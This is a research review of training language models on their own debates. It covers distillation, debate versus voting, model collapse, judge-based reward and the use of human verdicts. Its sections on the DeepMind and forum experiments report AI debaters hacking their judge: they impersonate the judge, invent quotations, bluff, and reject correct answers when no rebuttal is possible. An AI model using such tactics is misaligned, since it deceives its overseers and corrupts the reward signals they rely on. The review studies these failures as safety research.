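*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer alone, without a debate. The reward was 2 for matching the debate's final answer, 0.5 for the correct format, and up to 0.5 for brevity. On GSM-Plus, a set of modified school mathematics problems, six models gained an average of 8.92 percentage points over the same models answering alone before training. The gain over a three-copy debate before training was 2.38 points. Almost three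 quarters of the improvement therefore came from teaching one model to do what the group could already do, which is useful but doesn't raise the limit of what the models can do by much.

A second round added little and sometimes reduced accuracy. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 13.9 points on GSM-Plus in the first round and lost 2.8 in the second. Srivastava and colleagues attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills. Models with fewer than three billion parameters lost more than larger ones, but sampling their answers less randomly recovered up to 76% of the lost accuracy.

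*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MACA, in which three copies of a small model answer a problem, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The paper compares several ways of training on 1,500 problems. One trains the model to imitate the answers that agreed with the majority. Another pairs majority answers with minority ones, marks the majority answer as better, and trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

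For Llama-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, imitation reduced single-answer accuracy from 57.9% to 42.1%, while preference pairs raised it to 77.4%. The zero-gradient result helps explain why imitation didn't improve accuracy, but not why it did harm. Most majority answers are typical of what the model already writes, so copying them gives a weaker training signal than contrasting them with minority answers.

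| Method | Model and test | One answer, untrained | Debate, untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiagent Finetuning* | Phi-3, MATH | 45.6% | 53.4% | 58.8% in debate, 66.0% after five rounds |
| *Debate, Train, Evolve* | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Plus | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% alone |
| MACA | Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9% | 32.8% | 46.0% alone, 59.7% in debate |

MACA's starting scores are low partly because the researchers limited each response to 256 tokens, which is short for a competition problem. Some of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit, although Samanta and colleagues report that the models also improved when tested without it. The gains also varied, and for Phi-4B, training on preference pairs did not change the accuracy of single answers on MATH and slightly reduced it on MathQA, another set of problems.

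So a model can improve by training on its own debates, at least for a round or two. None of these teams trained a model on human debates for comparison, and none tested whether the model got better at arguing about questions that have no checkable answer.

### Whether debate adds anything to a vote

These gains could come from the exchange of reasons or from having several attempts. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by comparing debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. The comparison covered seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

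| Average accuracy on the seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the whole difference between voting and debate comes from the arithmetic test, where the model scored 99% with a plain vote and 76% with debate. Without that test, accuracy would be about 73% with either method. Even then, a vote gives a developer the same accuracy with much less computation.

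Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, each copy keeps a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each copy that gave that answer. Suppose each of three copies starts with a weight of 6 for fungus and 4 for water, so it says "fungus" with probability 0.6. After a round of three answers (including its own), it adds on average 1.8 to fungus and 1.2 to water. The new probability of "fungus" is on average 7.8 / 13, which is again 0.6.

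A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate may move the copies towards the truth or away from it, but the two effects cancel over many debates. The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, including itself. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition.

In this model, however, the copies count answers and ignore reasons. The theorem therefore shows that counting answers cannot improve the average belief, but not whether a good argument can. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each copy's own criticism of what it reads. If that criticism favours the right answer more often than not, belief drifts towards that answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when the copies give more weight to confident answers, provided that confident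 answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a rival theorem by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions.

The dispute is therefore about whether a model recognises a good argument more reliably than it produces one. Choi and colleagues found that the copies' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, so the models they tested seem to have had little of this ability, or made little use of it in debate. When the researchers used the answer key to let any copy that found the right answer keep it, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose to about 83%. The right answer often came up in the discussion, but the copies could not reliably identify it.

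### When identical copies agree on a mistake

Debate did better in a larger, more recent experiment. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) ran 6,925 debates on multiple-choice exam questions. In each debate, three copies of a model answered separately and then discussed the question for three rounds. The researchers call a change from a right majority to a wrong one a collapse, and the reverse a correction.

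The debates produced 253 collapses. Replaying them with every group keeping its first majority prevented 251 of these collapses but lost 804 corrections. Debate therefore helped about three times as often as it hurt, which a neutral process would be unlikely to produce.

Some of the benefit may come from extra computation, because each copy answered four times. A vote among twelve separate answers would be a fairer comparison than a vote among the first three. But in a follow-up with reasoning models, copies that revised their answers privately ended with fewer right answers than copies that read each other's answers, so reading the other answers does seem to help.

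The share of correct majorities that debate destroyed varied greatly between models. It was zero for the DeepSeek model, 2.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and between 5% and 48% for six Qwen models. Claude and Llama changed their answers about equally often, so they differed in which arguments persuaded them. Of the 253 majorities that collapsed, 149 started collapsing in the first round of discussion.

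Self-generated debates are hard to train on because, without the answer key, a collapse from a right answer to a wrong one looks the same as a correction. In both, some copies start with one answer, read an objection and agree on another. Subramaniam and colleagues chose exactly this kind of transcript to teach their critics to correct mistakes. In the replayed debates of Li and colleagues, 251 of the 1,055 changes between a right and a wrong majority went the wrong way. If those debates had been used as training data, nearly a quarter of the apparent corrections would have taught the model to give up a right answer. The training signal would still have been useful overall, but not for some models. In 200 debates among copies of GLM-4.6, Li and colleagues counted 6 collapses and 5 corrections.

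### Disagreement that copies do not reproduce

Many questions that people debate have no answer key, even in principle. A human record of debate on these questions is valuable because it shows the range of views and the reasons for each. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether models preserve that range. They collected questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas, political controversies and whether it is better to have many friends or a few close ones. Where they had data on human answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

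The five models often chose a neutral answer when they were asked these questions directly and offered that option. They were much more likely to take a side when they judged two opposing answers or took part in a debate that a model decided. The judges also tended to keep their initial position, regardless of which models debated.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more even-handed. But the finding suggests that if 55% of people favour one side and nearly all of a model's copies vote for it, training on the winning transcripts teaches the model that the question is settled. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models cannot fully capture human disagreement, even on topics where people are divided.

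Using different models restores some of the variety. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to find errors in GPT-4's answers. They calculated that a judge who always sided with whichever model was right would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model of the pair. The reduction was larger when the two models came from different companies. Actual debates failed to achieve most of this reduction. Models told to win exaggerated and invented evidence, while models told to reach agreement dropped objections the judge needed to hear.

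### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output can also reduce the variety of a model's answers without any vote. Suppose 2 out of 100 gardeners name a rare disease as the cause of some symptom, and a model learns to name it 2% of the time. The model then writes 100 answers, and a new model learns only from those. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If that happens, the new model never names it, and neither does any later model trained the same way.

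If the disease survives, its share moves up or down at random. Over many chains, the average share stays at 2%, as the zero-gradient result suggests. But if the process goes on long enough, about 98% of the chains lose the disease entirely, and the other 2% contain nothing else. This is how model collapse happens, and rare facts and minority opinions disappear first.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the effect in a small language model that they repeatedly fine-tuned on its own text. The damage was minor when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported the same year that models avoid collapse if developers add each new batch of generated text to the earlier data instead of replacing that data.

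The example with the gardeners shows why. If every new training set includes the original 100 answers and all the generated ones so far, the disease can never vanish from the data. Each new batch also makes up a smaller share of the data when it is added. The second batch is half, the third is a third, and the tenth is a tenth. The random error (measured as variance) that each batch adds shrinks with the square of its share. However long the process continues, the total error is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, times the error in the original sample.

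Records of human deliberation are therefore worth keeping in the training mixture even when a model generates most of the debates it trains on. This works only if the deliberation is human, which is a problem for collections that contain a lot of generated text, such as recent peer reviews.

Voting speeds up the loss of variety and pushes out the less likely answers. In the three-way example, an answer with a probability of 0.3 falls to 0.22, then 0.12, then 0.04 over three rounds. Keeping the original data slows this down, but the developer still can't tell whether the disappearing answer was an error or was correct, like Imran's fungus.

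### The sense of "circular" that survives

Experiments show that a model can improve by training on its own debates, so self-generated debate is not circular in that sense. Small models gained ten points or more on some mathematics tests, and part of that gain went beyond what an untrained group could do.

The transcripts still contain no evidence about the world beyond what is in the question and the model's weights. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, but it matters a great deal for the dead trees, because the deciding evidence was in a root that nobody had yet examined.

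The claim applies to every subject when it concerns selection, because a vote among copies of a model cannot distinguish a right answer they agree on from a mistake they share. Wilson and colleagues limit the problem to mistakes that follow a pattern, since scattered ones largely cancel out in training. Repeated training on these votes reinforces the patterned mistakes, which are the ones a developer would most want a debate to expose, while the growing agreement makes the model look more reliable.

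People share mistakes too. Ruth and Tomasz outvoted Imran, and a record of their vote would be no better as a label than a vote among copies of one model. But the three had looked at different things before they met, so the record of their discussion includes a photograph that two of them would not have thought to take.

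## Outside signals that break the circle

Correcting a mistake that all copies of a model share requires an outside signal, which is training information that the model being trained did not produce. Examples would be the laboratory's report on the dead apple trees and the opinion of a gardener who had read the debate. These signals differ in how much information they add and in how easily a debater can exploit them.

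### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | In the orchard | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answer | The laboratory finds honey fungus | The truth about one question | Many questions have no such answer |
| Human verdict | A gardener reads the debate and chooses fungus, with 70% confidence | What people find convincing, and how sure they are | People share mistakes and respond to style |
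| Document that only the debaters can read | Debaters quote the rainfall log to a judge who can't see it | Evidence that is not in the question or the model's weights | Debaters choose what to quote |
| Separate judge model | A different model picks the winner | Knowledge and habits from another training run | Debaters can learn its weaknesses |

A document provides evidence but doesn't settle which side is right, so researchers combine it with another signal. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early example from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Two copies of Claude 2 read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, saw only their arguments, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. The debaters learned to win, and the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 questions kept out of training,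 the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same answers. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the gain seems to have come from training the judge.

A separate judge model is often less independent than it looks because developers train most models on similar text. For example, two models trained on the same bad gardening advice may both wrongly attribute a failed crop to the weather.

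### Why judging can be easier than answering

It takes a lot of trial and error to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but only one multiplication to check that 89 × 97 works. Debate is meant to give the judge a similar shortcut. The critic searches a long solution for a faulty line, and the judge only has to check that line. A judge that could not have solved the problem may still be able to reward the right solutions.

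The shortcut fails when a fault in the reasoning doesn't settle the answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A critic can prove that crossing out digits is not a valid method, but a judge who has to rule on the answer must still work out the fraction properly. With a competition problem, that can mean solving it from the beginning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, acknowledge this difficulty in their own experiment at Google DeepMind, where the judge ruled on final answers. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.)

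Judging also fails if the judge doesn't check what it reads. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) tested five pairings of debaters and weaker judges on code and logic problems. In three, debate helped the judge more than a single adviser did. The critics in those pairings were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges treated criticisms as claims to verify. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and debate made no difference. Once a critic had spoken, those judges checked the work much less often and relied on the critic's word.

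Weaker models also tend to give in to a group. In debates run for *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a mistaken consensus in 34.4% of cases, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so in only 3.6%. Kenton and colleagues used Flash Lite as their judge. Ruling on one solution and one critique is a different task from resisting several peers, but the low correction rate is a reason to expect problems with Flash Lite as a judge.

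### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

The 2018 proposal for debate was a training method, and Kenton and colleagues tested it as one. Their experiment had two roles, Alice and Bob, and one model played both under different instructions. Each step of training worked like this:

1. Alice receives a competition mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
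3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, and Bob's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model that plays both roles. The judge never changes.

The debating model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

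The experiment compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, Alice had no opponent and the judge ruled on the solution alone. In the other, a program rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect reward.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
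| Judge, without Bob | 3 | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge, with Bob | 4 | 74.7% | Stayed about level |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Stayed about level |

Training with the judge alone scored 72.63%, training with debate 74.74%, and training on true answers 77.30%. Debate therefore gained about two percentage points, or about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. The 45% depends on a single run with true answers. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would have been 37% or 57%.

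Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs had similar peaks despite using different settings, including limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on Bob's critiques.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. This is judge hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of arguing correctly. Alice began to add remarks written as if they came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. A developer without the true answers would have seen only the rising reward and had no reason to stop.

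Tricks like these spread easily because they work on almost any problem. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the true answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. Majority votes have a similar problem, because errors that follow a pattern do far more damage than scattered ones.

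Alice did not develop the same tricks when Bob was in the debate, although some solutions still took shortcuts or declared the problem flawed. Slower training could explain part of the difference. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to a quarter of its value in the runs without Bob, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A run without Bob at the lower rate would show how much of the protection comes from having an opponent. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, so the critic probably has to improve along with Alice.

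### When the critic hacks the judge

Bob can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy then collapsed. Bob also had the advantage of seeing the solution before writing his critique. Limiting the visible critique to 150 words fixed the collapse. His private reasoning could still be as long as he needed. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may hide them from the judge.

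Even with the limit, Bob wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained irrefutable flaws. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob earned reward only when the judge voted against Alice, and by late in training Bob rarely conceded. Reward can also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, because solving the problems was the easier way to win.

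Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob, because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer after training. That is reasonable if the goal is a better problem solver, but the dishonesty makes the debate transcripts poor training data. A developer who fine-tuned another model to imitate every speaker in them would teach it Bob's bluffs along with Alice's solutions.

The bluffing was worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning in private and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Bob then routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. When Alice could reply to the critique, accuracy rose almost to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. A reply didn't help the normal judge, and Elasky also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, so they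 seem to matter mainly when the judge can't check the critique itself.

Another test suggests that the judge limits progress more than the critic does. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but progressed slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that its verdicts were too hard to change.

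### A smaller experiment with a different failure

Another team described a similar experiment on an online forum in 2026. The debaters were copies of the model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A proposer solved a mathematics problem and a critic attacked the solution. The proposer's final accuracy was between those of the same two baselines, training with the judge alone and training on true answers. This fits the DeepMind result, but the results come from a single run of each method, so the order could be partly luck.

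In the version with four turns, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were. The critic often agreed at first that a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. DeepMind's judge had made the opposite mistake without Bob. It had learned nothing, and Alice's tricks led it to accept too many wrong answers.

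The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions are rejected, but they still earn 0.15 more reward on average than wrong ones, so training moves the model towards them. The reward stops being useful only when that difference disappears.

The team also tried a stronger judge, a copy of Qwen3-30B itself. At the start of training, it could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic had little to add. Training with debate, with the judge alone or with the true answers gave similar accuracy. The judge still came to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

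This judge was not really a separate model, yet its verdicts were nearly as useful as the true answers. Evidently, a model's own judgment can be a good training signal when the model recognises right answers much better than it writes them. However, Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had largely mastered these problems before training, and that the team had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit. A run of 100 steps costs about $250, so repeating the experiment several times on harder problems would be affordable.

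### Whether debaters need human examples

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B to argue about stories that the judge could not read. They first fine-tuned it on 97 human debates from the earlier New York University study and 335 debates by GPT-4 Turbo. People wrote 564 of the 2,574 speeches, or 22%.

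The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn, it wrote two versions of a speech for the same side. The version that left the judge more confident in that side became the preferred one in a preference pair. After the model trained on these pairs, the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher, although the judge had not changed. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story.

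The debaters may not have learned much about answering each other. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two opposing cases, each written without seeing the other, so most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both sides. The debaters' skill carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, whose verdicts ranked them in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.98). For models trained to persuade without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51. Trying a second judge is an easy way to test for judge hacking, since a trick that works on only one judge is unlikely to be a good argument.

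samarnesen (2024), in *NYU Debate Training Update*, an earlier report on the same project, explains what the human transcripts contributed. Without them, the models were wordy and vague and began with greetings, like pupils in a school debate. Just 102 human transcripts made them briefer, more combative and better at using evidence. The models also picked up the debaters' slang, which adding GPT-4 transcripts reduced. The newer model in the DeepMind experiment seems to have learned its roles from written instructions, so developers may no longer need human debates for this purpose.

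Models can also develop some habits of debate without any examples. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for accuracy and correct formatting, and its accuracy on a number puzzle rose from almost zero to about 58% over 250 steps of training. By step 120, its reasoning read like two people working together and calling themselves "we".

Unlike the self-generated debates in the previous section, this result relied on checking answers to select which reasoning the model should repeat. Without such selection, debate can replace correct answers with wrong ones. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a reasoning model answered the same questions. The share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly fell from 75% to 73% after the copies debated, but did not change when each copy revised its answers alone.

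A special corpus of human debates therefore seems unnecessary for puzzles with checkable answers. The model may still have depended on human argument, because its pretraining data must have contained a great deal of it. Reinforcement learning may have made an existing habit more common instead of creating a new one. The model also learned some parts of deliberation better than others. Reconciliation, in which conflicting views are brought together in a shared conclusion, hardly increased. This makes sense for a number puzzle, where a wrong attempt has nothing to contribute to a compromise, but it means puzzles alone may give a model little practice in settling disputes.

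### Teaching a judge from human verdicts

Human records remain useful for training AI judges. The New York team wanted GPT-4 Turbo to state how likely each debater was to be right, but its confidence predicted its accuracy poorly. Its error rate also rose by ten percentage points when the researchers added a sentence to the losing side's speech that only restated the question with the wrong answer.

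They fine-tuned the judge model on human verdicts, most of which stated the human judge's confidence. The model's accuracy on debates between models rose from 69% to 74%, and the added sentence no longer had any effect. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.29 to 0.17. Lower scores are better, and the original model had done worse than a judge that always says 50%, which would score 0.25.

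The team also tried training the judge model on the correct answers, but human verdicts gave better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. This was true even though roughly a tenth of the human verdicts were wrong. samarnesen suggests that this is because the correct answers come without confidences. If a story shows that the family travelled for money, a model trained on the correct answer learns to be certain of it even when the debate was close. If it is trained instead on the verdict of a human who was 60% sure, it learns that the arguments left room for doubt.

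### Measuring a model judge against people

Before trusting a model judge, a developer can compare it with people. For example, a human panel and the model judge could read the same 100 debates from early in a training run and decide whether each proposer's claim survived the criticism. Later in the run, the developer could repeat the test with 100 new debates.

| Verdicts | Early debates | Late debates |
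|---|---|---|
| a: both accept | 50 | 25 |
| b: people accept, model rejects | 10 | 35 |
| c: people reject, model accepts | 16 | 5 |
| d: both reject | 24 | 35 |
| Agreement | 74% | 60% |
| MCC | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Agreement is a + d as a share of all the debates. It can flatter a bad judge. People accepted 60 claims in each set, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with them 60% of the time without reading a word. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare their judge with the true answers, and it works equally well with human verdicts:

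MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

For the early debates, this is (50 × 24 − 10 × 16) / √(60 × 66 × 34 × 40) = 1,040 / 2,321, or 0.45. A perfect match would score 1. A judge whose verdicts were unrelated to the panel's would score 0. By convention, a judge that accepted everything would also score 0.

The four counts are more informative than either summary. Between the two tests, the number of claims that people accepted but the model rejected rose from 10 to 35. If the panel has kept the same standards, the critic has probably learned to sway the model in ways that don't work on people. The developer could then limit the length of the critiques, replace the judge or stop the run.

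The 74% figure is hard to interpret until the developer knows how often people agree with each other. If a second panel agreed with the first in 80% of debates, the model would be close to the human level. With only 100 debates, the margin of error on the model's 74% is about nine percentage points, so the test couldn't show whether the model was below that level.

Confidence needs to be checked separately from the verdicts. If the model assigns 90% confidence to every early verdict, its Brier score against the panel is 0.74 × 0.1² + 0.26 × 0.9², or 0.218. At 74% confidence, the score would improve to 0.192 with the same verdicts. This matters when the confidence is also the reward, as it was in the New York experiment, because an overconfident judge gives the debaters large rewards for small advantages.

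Existing records can supply the early test, but the late test needs fresh human verdicts because those records contain no arguments by a critic trained for weeks to beat this particular judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give people a similar role. They expect models to judge the debates while people design the rules and audit the results.

A model judge can also agree with people and be wrong. The judges in the New York study of human debaters were wrong about one time in six, and a model that copied them perfectly would be wrong just as often. Including some questions with known answers would show how often the panel and the model make the same mistake.

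### Disputes that nobody can check

All the debate-training experiments described here used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to questions of value or taste, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. Developers most need an alternative to answer keys for these questions.

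Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress on such questions with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not mistakes both models make. Human verdicts are the obvious way to find those mistakes, and the ratings of philosophical arguments by Cooper and colleagues could provide a small test.

Human verdicts are more than a substitute for a missing answer key when the right answer depends partly on what people value. Whether Ruth, Imran and Tomasz should spend £900 on a drain before the laboratory's results arrive depends partly on how they feel about losing the money or another tree. A model can work out the odds, but it has to learn from people how they weigh those losses.
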